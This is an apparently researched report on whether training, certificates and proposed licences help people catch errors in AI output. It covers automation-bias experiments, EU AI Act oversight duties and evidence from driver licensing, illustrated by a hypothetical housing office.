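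The workshop had a clearer effect on what pupils did next. When they had accepted an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Clerc and colleagues therefore suggest that the workshop made pupils more likely to act on a problem they had noticed. This would help a clerk who doubts a date in a letter but sends the letter anyway. The workshop pupils' final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

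However, the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been weaker or less interested. The d′ in this study also measures how well pupils told good prompts from incomplete ones, which is only part of catching a wrong answer.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people play the part of a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate model answers and pick which of two responses would earn a higher reward. The game also includes examples of manipulative language. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play it for about 15 minutes or to watch a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money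 without a cause, or promoted a hotel.

The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower among people who had played the game. In the video group, 32.4% agreed to give money to the chatbot that had no cause. If the average effect applied there, the game would cut that share to about 22%. But players also resisted the charity and the hotel more often, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build general resistance. The game seems to have raised players' suspicion more than their ability to tell bad requests from good ones, which is the equivalent here of telling wrong letters from right ones.

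Among people who gave anything, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign of better judgement. This is weak evidence, because only about 15 people in the video group gave to that chatbot and no real money was involved. The game also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted.

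*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, which should provide more evidence on whether people can learn to judge advice. Over four weekly lessons, half the classes learned a routine for making decisions: set out the decision, review the evidence, compare the alternatives, weigh the criteria, then act and update. The prompts for each step got shorter each week, until students had to remember the routine themselves. Half the classes with the routine and half of those without it also used an AI tool in the lessons.

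After the lessons, the students who had used AI judged ten pieces of AI advice without any prompts. Some advice was correct, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, didn't fit the person's values or was based on too little information. The mix made it possible to tell better judgement from greater distrust.

The registry entry gives no results, and Xiong registered the trial only after it had finished, so readers can't be sure that the outcomes were fixed in advance. More students also dropped out of the group that used AI without the routine. In one assessment of how students changed their answers after seeing AI advice, 103 of that group's 120 students took part, compared with 114 of the 120 who had learned the routine with AI.

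### Instruction in prompting

Many workplace courses teach people to write better prompts. A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggests that such training can do harm when the AI is wrong. They recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some GPT-4, some GPT-4 with a short overview of prompting, and some no AI. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more work and finished about a quarter faster.

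The researchers also chose a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right recommendation, according to Harvard Business School. The share was 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people with AI "kind of switch off their brains" and follow its recommendation.

That explains why GPT-4 lowered accuracy, but not why the overview might have lowered it further. Consultants who knew more about prompting may have trusted the tool more, and may also have got longer or better-argued versions of the same wrong answer. The gap could also be due to chance. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between the two kinds of task and the three conditions, each group had about 126 people, and the 10.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

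The overview taught people to get more out of GPT-4, not to check it, so the experiment doesn't show that training in checking would fail. But an office shouldn't count a prompting course as preparation for oversight. A course can make people more or less suspicious of AI without improving their judgement. The text about mistakes in the Estonian experiment seems to have made people too ready to reject AI output, and the GPT-4 overview may have made people too ready to accept it.

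### Practice with a tool that fails

People who use a reliable machine mostly learn that it is reliable. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Researchers in Berlin tried making the machine fail during training.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some people saw the system miss a fault, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded (omission errors).

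However, they were as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis (a commission error). This limits what the training can do, but it is also mildly encouraging, because they seem to have learned something specific about the alarms. If the misses had only made them distrust the system, they should have checked its diagnoses more too. With 24 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

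A clerk at the housing office who has found wrong dates in letters that the tool didn't flag may start reading unflagged letters, but still follow a wrong recommendation to refuse an application. Training clerks to catch both kinds of error would need examples of errors the tool missed and of wrong recommendations it made.

In another Berlin experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They concluded that bad experiences with the aid had stronger effects than good ones. A few planted failures might therefore offset many hours of work without one, although the effect could fade over the next long run without a failure.

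Instruction alone sometimes helps too. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which researchers explained automation bias to some participants and urged them to verify the automation's output. Those participants did better than the control group, which suggests that training can reduce automation bias even if it can't prevent it.

Planted failures have another advantage over experience at work because the trainer knows the right answer and can tell people at once when they have missed something. People may not find this out for themselves. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers,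 but not reliably whether the change had helped. Feedback could help them learn this, and it was part of the treatment that raised d′ most in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

### Teaching where a tool fails

A more targeted course tells people which kinds of task the tool gets wrong. In 2022 and 2023, Mozannar and colleagues built a system that sorted an AI's past answers into groups, found groups where the AI did badly and taught users a description of each. After this training, people using an image-recognition model classified images more accurately, but the training didn't help people answer exam-style questions using GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

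Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They began by defining when a pattern of errors is worth teaching. For any group of tasks,

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers,

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

A pattern with low coverage accounts for too few errors to be worth remembering. A pattern with a low error ratio includes mostly right answers, so people who follow it will reject good work. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three is wrong, but suggest a lower minimum where mistakes are dangerous.

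These measures connect directly to sensitivity. If a clerk rejects every letter in a group and accepts all others, the clerk's catch rate equals the group's coverage. Suppose that the housing tool writes 1,000 letters, of which 20 contain serious errors, and the office could teach its clerks either of two patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong letters included | Right letters included | Coverage | Error ratio | d′ of a clerk who rejects them all |
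|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters about subtenants | 12 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 60% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Letters that contain a date | 19 of 20 | 900 of 980 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.3 |

The pattern about dates covers more errors but barely separates wrong letters from right ones. With the pattern about subtenants, even a clerk who knows no housing law reaches a d′ of 2.3, far higher than people achieved in most of the experiments with AI advice. In practice the clerk would check those 32 letters carefully rather than reject them all, which would remove most of the false alarms.

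Stringham and colleagues then found teachable patterns in GPT-3.5's answers, so a lack of patterns didn't explain the earlier failure. In health questions, two subjects met the threshold for a teachable pattern and accounted for 36.7% of the errors, while in mathematics every subject met it.

One likely cause was poor automatic descriptions, since a user who learns a wrong description will check the wrong things. The researchers rated how well the generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). The method from 2023 never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, often did better, but its scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5.

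The other likely cause was that the earlier study measured success by how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Someone might learn that the AI is bad at statistics, rightly ignore its answer and still get the question wrong because they can't do statistics either. The Estonian pupils had the same difficulty after rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answers. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict when the AI would fail.

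Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI. They then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 predicted its failures more accurately the second time. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 for the others.

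No participants repeated the questions without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them a second time. The results by topic suggest that the descriptions helped with some topics and hurt with others. On questions about general facts, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%. On moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, and on machine learning from 50% to 8%. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question.

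A clerk who learns that letters about subtenants are often wrong still has to recognise a subtenant in the file, so a description of the pattern needs to include examples of cases that fall just outside it. Participants in the study also made their predictions without seeing the AI's answers, so the study shows that teaching can help people decide when to use a tool, but not that it would help them catch a particular error in a letter already on the screen.

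### Lasting, transfer and updates

The courses and lessons for chatbot users differ in what they changed and in how demanding their tests were:

| Training | Main change | When the test took place | What people were tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT's limits | More suspicion | Straight afterwards | Maths puzzles not in the text |
| Two-hour workshop | More follow-up questions, perhaps higher d′ | Two days later | Science problems not in the workshop |
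| Role-play game | More resistance to good and bad requests | In the same session | Conversations not in the game |
| Failure patterns | Better predictions of the AI's errors in most subjects | In the same session | The same questions as before the training |

None of these tests shows that an improvement lasts. The longest delay between training and testing was two days, and a clerk might not meet a serious error in that time. Data collection in Xiong's trial ended less than six weeks after the last lesson, so its results couldn't show whether a yearly course is enough either. An office could check whether improvement lasts by giving clerks a short test with planted errors straight after a course, then an equally hard one with new letters six months later. It would also need to give both tests to clerks who hadn't taken the course, because everyone gains experience in six months.

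The best evidence that training carries over comes from the French workshop, where pupils practised on other subjects and then behaved differently on science problems. They had learned a procedure for comparing the question with what they needed to know, and then the answer with the question. In Berlin, the experience of missed alarms didn't carry over even from one function of a machine to another. People may transfer a general procedure more easily than a lesson about a particular failure, but two small studies with such different tasks can't establish that.

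Lessons about particular failures are also the most likely to go out of date. Stringham and colleagues applied the same standard to two models' errors on 4,900 school maths problems. Five teachable patterns accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who checked only for that pattern, and always spotted it, would still miss almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

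Both models are now old, and current models make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to sort into simple groups, but an office can still look for patterns in its own tool's errors. If 2% of its letters are wrong overall, a group where 10% are wrong is worth a warning, even though 10% is well below the threshold Stringham and colleagues used.

None of the trials retrained or retested people after changing the AI model. Suppose an update corrects the tool's letters about subtenants. A clerk who still rejects them all will send back 32 good letters in every 1,000, wasting £320 at £10 each. The clerk may also give less attention to a new kind of error that the update introduces. A clerk who compares every deadline with the regulation doesn't need to know which ones the tool gets wrong, so that habit should remain more useful after an update than a list of known faults.

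The office could therefore teach the checking procedure once, with practice and feedback, and revise the list of known faults after each update to the tool. The sample of letters it checks after an update would show which faults to add or remove.

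## Legal duties and certificates for AI users today

Employers in the European Union already have to help their staff understand the AI tools they use, but the law doesn't require a test or a certificate. Stricter duties for people who oversee high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the Department of Labor's guidance on AI literacy is voluntary, while lawyers and doctors answer for their work under professional rules that mostly predate AI.

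| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that develop AI systems or use them at work | Support the AI literacy of their staff | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design the systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
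| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support | The same two dates |
| US AI Literacy Framework | Nobody | Employers may use it to plan training | Published 13 February 2026 |

### AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 applies to "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A housing office in the EU would be a deployer, as would a freelancer who drafts a proposal with a chatbot. A patient who asks a chatbot about their symptoms at home would not be a deployer, so Article 4 does not require anyone to train the patient.

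The original wording required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as far as they could, but did not define "sufficient". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it on 27 July 2026. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They still have to consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The new text adds that they do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual.

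Suppose the housing office runs a suitable course, but half the clerks still don't realise that the tool can invent a deadline. A regulator could have argued under the old wording that their literacy was insufficient, but under the new wording the office has probably done its duty by running the course. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as a binding duty of means, which requires an effort but not a particular result.

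The European Commission had first proposed dropping the duty on companies and having governments promote AI literacy instead. The final law keeps the duty but weakens it, giving the burden on employers, especially small ones, as a reason. Its preamble cites no evidence on whether the old duty had made anyone better at using AI.

National regulators have been able to enforce Article 4 of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, quotes Commission guidance that they could impose penalties, and reports that enforcement is more likely if someone can trace an incident to a lack of training. Before that date, an Irish regulator said Article 4 would not be enforced on its own, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*.

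Organisations don't have to measure what their staff know, and an internal record of training is enough proof, according to the Commission's answers in AESIA's *Article 4*, a page from Spain's AI regulator. The answers also say that merely asking staff to read a tool's instructions may not be enough, and that people who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should know that it can make things up. These answers predate the July 2026 wording, but Clemens confirms that it still requires no certificate. According to slides from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the Act requires neither standardised training nor external certificates.

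Clemens advises freelancers that a one-page note on how they use AI and a dated list of what they have learned are enough to comply. The housing office could similarly comply by recording that every clerk attended a suitable course, without knowing whether any of them can spot a wrong date.

### Overseers of high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, in credit scoring, and by public authorities to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A tool that recommends whether to give someone housing assistance would probably count as high-risk, but one that only drafts letters about decisions the clerks have made probably would not. The office might therefore need a trained overseer only for the first tool, even though a wrong deadline in a letter can make a tenant miss the chance to appeal.

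Article 14 is mainly a duty on the developer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer has to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
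- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

This list covers noticing a problem, deciding what to do and intervening. It is weaker on finding out whether an output is wrong, because it doesn't guarantee the overseer a separate source to check against, such as the regulation or the tenant's file. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since reading about ChatGPT's mistakes made the Estonian pupils more suspicious of its answers but not clearly better at judging them.

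For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm 16%. The share would be higher if they made the same mistakes because they were looking at the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

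Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Authority lets overseers change what happens, and competence and training help them know when to do so. The paragraph doesn't mention time or workload, though a regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of "necessary support". A clerk with a certificate could meet the other three requirements on paper and still have only 90 seconds per case.

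Other parts of Article 26 could make oversight more useful. An organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use of the system and inform the developer or distributor and the regulator. Organisations must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on what the logs record, the office could see how often each overseer rejects an output, but it would still have to find out which outputs were wrong.

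The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed both. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the Commission can also limit the application of Article 14 where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

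Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the housing office starts using an existing recommendation tool in 2027 and its design stays much the same, the office may have no duty under Article 26 until August 2030.

Neither article specifies how to prove that an overseer is competent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that a checklist takes few resources but ineffective oversight can pass it, while experiments with real overseers take far more and their results depend on the setting.

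*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes three levels of training. Everyone would learn the basics, people who use AI in their jobs would also learn how their own tools fail, and overseers of high-risk systems would learn to detect faults and override the system. Employers would assess and document each overseer's competence, and review the assessment every year or whenever the system changed. The brief doesn't specify how to assess competence, but a test with planted errors would fit.

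### American guidance and the professions

The US Labor Department's framework has five content areas, which the National Law Review lists as understanding AI principles, exploring AI uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating AI outputs and using AI responsibly. Evaluating outputs is the closest to oversight. The framework also recommends hands-on practice with tasks from the worker's own job, and frequent updates as the tools change. This advice is sensible given the results of the training trials, but no employer has to follow it or show that workers have learned anything.

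Courts are stricter with lawyers, who answer for whatever they file. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies existing professional duties to generative AI, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and can't do, and how much they should check depends on the tool and the task. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources.

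Some US judges have also required a statement about AI with each filing. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked anything it wrote. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule but decided against it in 2024.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, took a similar position in its 2024 guidance. It holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and expects them to apply their own judgement to the output. State boards can draw on the guidance when they discipline a doctor, though it is not binding.

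Compliance with these professional rules depends much more on the finished work than on training. A lawyer who checks every citation has met the duty to check, and one who files an invented case has not, whatever AI training either has had. Judging the finished work works well for citations because a judge can look them up, but people may still disagree about whether a doctor should have followed a tool's diagnosis, even after the patient's illness is known.

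### The certificates on offer

Many certificates take little time to earn. Copilot Academy's *AI literacy course* lasts one hour, costs €49 per person and has no entry requirements. The seller offers its certificate as proof that staff have the knowledge required by Article 4 of the EU AI Act, although the law requires neither a certificate nor a specific level of knowledge. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* also promotes a certificate but acknowledges that the law doesn't require one.

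An hour is also too short for a useful planted-error test. At six minutes a letter, a housing clerk would need the whole hour to check just ten letters.

AI companies offer longer courses. Google's AI Essentials, launched in 2024, takes under ten hours and covers using AI at work, with a section on responsible use. Anthropic's AI Fluency course teaches four skills, including "discernment", which includes judging the quality of AI output. OpenAI announced a certification programme in September 2025 and aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. In its AI Foundations course, people practise tasks in ChatGPT and get feedback from it, including help in learning when to doubt its output.

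ICDL, the organisation formerly behind the European Computer Driving Licence, is more independent because it doesn't sell an AI model. It certifies people in AI as well as older computer skills, using supervised tests. Supervision shows that candidates answered without help, but not that the questions measure oversight. The usual ICDL format is 36 questions in 45 minutes, or 75 seconds each. A candidate could spot an obvious planted mistake in that time, but could hardly trace a doubtful claim through a regulation and a case file.

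In Britain's government-backed scheme, people who complete short courses on the free AI Skills Hub earn a digital badge that they can show to any employer, according to Velasco and colleagues. Companies develop the courses, which the scheme assesses against a national benchmark. A badge shows that someone completed an approved course, which is weaker evidence of oversight skill than a score for catching errors.

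The sellers' interests help explain what the courses teach. An AI company gains customers when people use its tools more, and a training company gains them when employers believe they need a certificate. Velasco and colleagues argue that corporate training mostly aims at productivity, while the law addresses whether people understand how AI fails. Consultants given a prompting lesson did no better, and perhaps worse, when GPT-4 was wrong, which shows why the difference matters.

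The same brief found no published evidence that any corporate or public AI literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for. It judges programmes partly by the old standard of "sufficient" literacy. The new standard is easier to meet, but employers who want staff to catch errors still have no published results for comparing courses.

Velasco and colleagues therefore advise against introducing an official certificate until someone has developed a valid way to measure learning. They argue that a certificate introduced sooner would lend authority to untested courses. Waiting also has a drawback, because employers are buying courses in the meantime. The housing office could compare two courses without waiting for a national standard by giving clerks from each the same planted-error test.

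### Whether oversight duties excuse bad systems

Some critics think that legally requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that the policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they can't do reliably. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the person overseeing it is blamed, while the officials who bought it and the company that built it escape much of the blame.

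The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows how blame can shift. Accident investigators faulted both the operator and the company, but only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator, whose own conduct was serious, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Whether oversight legitimises a bad tool depends on what would have happened without the oversight. In the housing office's first example, 4 letters in 200 contained serious errors, and the clerk's check reduced the number that reached tenants to 1.6. If the office would have used the tool anyway, the check spares tenants 2.4 wrong letters. If the office adopted the tool only because a clerk would check it, the checked letters should be compared with letters written by hand. If clerks writing by hand made one serious error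 in 200 letters, tenants would be worse off with the tool, even with the check.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The housing office, for example, would have to test its clerks on the tool's real mistakes before buying it. Testing would cost more than a course, but the office would learn whether the clerks' checks work while it could still decide against the tool.

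Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a narrower criticism in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The Act requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A developer can put a warning on the screen but has no control over an office that counts letters per hour. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can check that a warning exists much more easily than whether a clerk stayed aware of the bias. Article 26(2) partly fills the gap by making the employer responsible for training and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

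Defenders of oversight can reply that a named, trained person with authority to stop a system is better than nobody. Even with a modest d′, that person can catch some errors, and they can notice a repeated mistake and have the tool switched off without catching every wrong letter. Tenants also gain someone who can reconsider a decision. Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, so the Act doesn't offer oversight as a substitute for a sound system.

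This reply is convincing only if the authority to stop the tool is real. A clerk whose manager will ask why forty letters are late has less authority than the job description suggests. The office could reduce that pressure by not counting the delay against the clerk. It should also record who chose the tool and who set the workload, so that an investigation after a failure examines those decisions as well as the actions of the person who clicked "approve".

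## Licensing AI users like drivers: the proposals and the evidence

An AI certificate shows that someone finished a course or passed a test, but nobody needs one to use a chatbot. A licence would be required by law. Several writers have proposed licences for AI users, usually comparing AI with cars. Researchers have spent decades studying what makes new drivers safer, so there is evidence to test the comparison.

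### Proposals for an AI driver's licence

The most detailed proposal is *The AI Driver's Licence*, which Joshua W and others posted on the forum LessWrong when GPT-4o was one of the leading models. Users of "advanced" AI systems would need a licence, and suppliers would have to check that their customers had one. An international standards body such as ISO would decide what people must know. Independent organisations would run the exams and issue the licences. Governments would audit the issuers and the AI suppliers, and penalise those that broke the rules.

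Applicants would study online, pass an online exam and prove their identity, but they would not need a background check. The proposal estimates that this would take 5 to 12 hours in total, and that a British driving licence takes three to six months and costs about $2,000. One AI licence would cover every advanced system and would be permanent unless new models required more training.

The proposal is meant to reduce deliberate misuse and accidents within organisations. It would do little to stop misuse, since a fraudster can pass an ethics exam and nobody would check their record. An exam might do more to prevent accidents, but the proposal doesn't yet set a syllabus, so it is unclear whether people would learn to catch errors.

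The scope doesn't fit these aims well either. The suggested licence would cover whatever the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, which depends mostly on what people use a system for. So the housing clerk probably wouldn't need a licence for the tool that drafts letters, and neither would someone planning a fraud with an ordinary chatbot.

Newspaper writers have made looser versions of the same comparison. In Gulf News' *Do we need “licence” to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, Hussam Al Hamadi of the University of Dubai argues that many people use chatbots without knowing the tools' limits or how much private information they are giving away. Al Hamadi accepts that not everyone may need an official licence, and would settle for an accessible certificate or optional courses. *Give our children a licence to think*, in Singapore's Business Times, applies the idea to children, who would learn the risks,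 show that they are competent and be allowed to use AI more freely in stages.

Other schemes take their names from driver licensing but are really courses. *High schoolers now need an AI driver's license too* compares AI in 2025 with cars in 1915, and describes using AI, like driving, as a skill that everyone needs because it has become hard to avoid. Cyberwise's *AI Driver's Ed* gives teenagers eight rules and argues for teaching judgement instead of restricting access. The European Computer Driving Licence was an earlier course of this kind for workplaces, and nobody needed it to use a computer.

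### Licences for developers

Better-known calls for AI licensing concern the companies that build the models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress to create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US communications regulator from 2013 to 2017, opposes this in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The regulator oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies, which in Wheeler's experience came to protect their holders from competition more than they controlled what the holders did. He would instead require every supplier to meet standards for the effects of its AI products, and create an agency to enforce them.

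*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues for regulating how people apply AI instead of how companies develop it, partly because this can make those most responsible for a harm directly liable. This argument does not by itself support licensing users, because a licence restricts everyone in advance, while liability affects only people who cause harm.

The two kinds of licence also address different problems. Licensing the developer might make the housing tool's letters more accurate, but the office still wouldn't know which clerks can catch the remaining errors.

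### Arguments for and against licensing users

The best argument for a user licence is that a user's mistakes often harm other people rather than the user, who therefore has too little reason to check the tool's output. A licence that the authorities can withdraw gives the user more to lose. However, the housing office can already withdraw a clerk's access to the tool without a new law. The case for a state licence is therefore stronger for users whom no employer or profession supervises, such as a freelancer whose mistakes harm clients.

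A compulsory licence could also set a minimum standard, which today's certificates don't provide. But the proposal on LessWrong would let issuers compete as a way to get the system running quickly, with the cheapest and most convenient licences expected to be the most successful. Competition would also give issuers a reason to make the exam easy, unless the international standard set its difficulty.

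Any licence keeps some people out. The proposal itself cites florists as a trade where licences restrict competition and raise prices with little benefit to safety. It would therefore keep the price low, perhaps with government subsidies, but applicants' time also costs money. For a clerk paid £18 an hour, 5 to 12 hours would cost the office £90 to £216. If the course raised the clerk's catch rate by 5 percentage points, it would prevent 0.02 × 0.05 × £500 = 50p of loss per letter in the first housing example, and would pay for itself after 180 to 432 letters. Someone who rarely uses AI might never recover the cost, and an office would not recover it if its clerks learned nothing useful.

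Enforcement would be difficult outside workplaces. Wheeler notes that anyone can download open AI models for free, and compares their use under a licensing system to pirate radio. The US regulator finds illegal stations by tracing their signals from vehicles. A model running on someone's own laptop gives off no such signal, and there is no supplier to check the user's licence. The LessWrong proposal acknowledges that users could turn to foreign services or a black market, and that the scheme would depend heavily on other countries adopting the same rules. Employers can enforce a rule much more easily because they control their staff's accounts.

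AI tools also change faster than a licensing body could easily follow. The two leading models in Epoch AI's October 2026 tests already had newer versions in its November review. The proposal is for a single licence rather than several classes, partly because the AI equivalent of a truck licence might soon be out of date. But a general exam can't test whether people know the faults of the tool they use.

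One reader of the post objected that every licence ultimately rests on the threat of force. That is also true of driving licences and of laws in general, so it doesn't show that an AI licence would be a bad one. The reader also predicted that the exam would test obedience to arbitrary rules written by committees and pressure groups, and that companies would use it to block competitors. The worry about the exam is harder to dismiss, because someone can pass a quiz on AI and still not check its output at work.

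### What has reduced car crashes

Driver education is the part of driver licensing that most resembles an AI literacy course. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) examined seven systematic reviews of driver education and found improvements in knowledge and driving performance, but no reduction in crashes or injuries, whether people were taught before or after getting their licence.

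Graduated licensing, which gives new drivers limited permissions and extends them with experience, has a better record. According to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, concluded that these schemes reduce crashes among young drivers. Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, reviewed a wider range of measures, including police checks and changes to vehicles.

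| Measure | Change in crashes | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver education at school, before the licence | 3% more | 2% fewer to 8% more | Akbari and colleagues |
| Driver education after the licence | 2% fewer | 4% fewer to 1% more | Akbari and colleagues |
| Graduated licensing | 21% fewer injury crashes per head of population | 2% to 46% fewer across five studies | Russell and colleagues |
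| Police checks for drunk driving | 17% fewer | 14% to 20% fewer | Fisa and colleagues |
| Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids | 49% fewer single-vehicle crashes | 42% to 55% fewer | Fisa and colleagues |

The rows cover different kinds of crash, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. The range for graduated licensing shows how much individual studies differed, while the other ranges show the statistical uncertainty of an average.

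Driver education may have a small benefit that fades. In a 1983 trial in DeKalb, Georgia, lessons with an instructor reduced crashes by 13.1% in the first six months, according to a later analysis, but the benefit disappeared after one to two years. *Learning to Drive Safely* cites a review that estimated that ordinary driver education reduces crashes per licensed driver by 0% to 5% over the first 6 to 12 months. The results for older drivers are less clear. Akbari and colleagues cite a review in which training tailored to individual older drivers reduced crashes, but they also list it among the reviews that found little or no direct effect.

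Everyone in these trials needed a licence, with or without the extra lessons, so the trials compared ways of preparing to drive, not licensing with no licensing. The results therefore don't show that driving tests are useless. But drivers who took the extra lessons learned more and still crashed about as often as the others, which is a warning against judging an AI course by a knowledge quiz.

Driver education can even do harm by getting people on the road earlier. Akbari and colleagues report that teaching it at school led teenagers to get their licences sooner, at an age when driving is riskier. *Novice driver research findings*, a summary published by the UK government, warns of the same effect and adds that improvements in attitudes rarely last more than a few months.

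An AI certificate could have a similar effect if it encouraged an office to use the tool more. Suppose the housing tool writes 1,000 letters, 20 of them with serious errors, and the clerks catch 60% of those, so eight wrong letters reach tenants. If certified clerks persuade the office to use the tool for 1,300 letters, 26 will have serious errors and, at the same catch rate, 10.4 will reach tenants. The certificate would have to raise the catch rate to 69% to keep the number reaching tenants at eight. This calculation leaves out any mistakes clerks would have made writing the extra 300 letters by hand.

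### Whether instruction or limits did the work

Graduated licensing usually has two stages before a full licence. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* describes a learner stage, in which a fully licensed driver supervises, and an intermediate stage, in which teenagers drive unsupervised but not in the riskiest conditions, such as at night or with young passengers. Its pooled estimate is a 19% reduction in road accidents, close to the median of 21% that Russell and colleagues found, but the paper rates the quality of the evidence as low.

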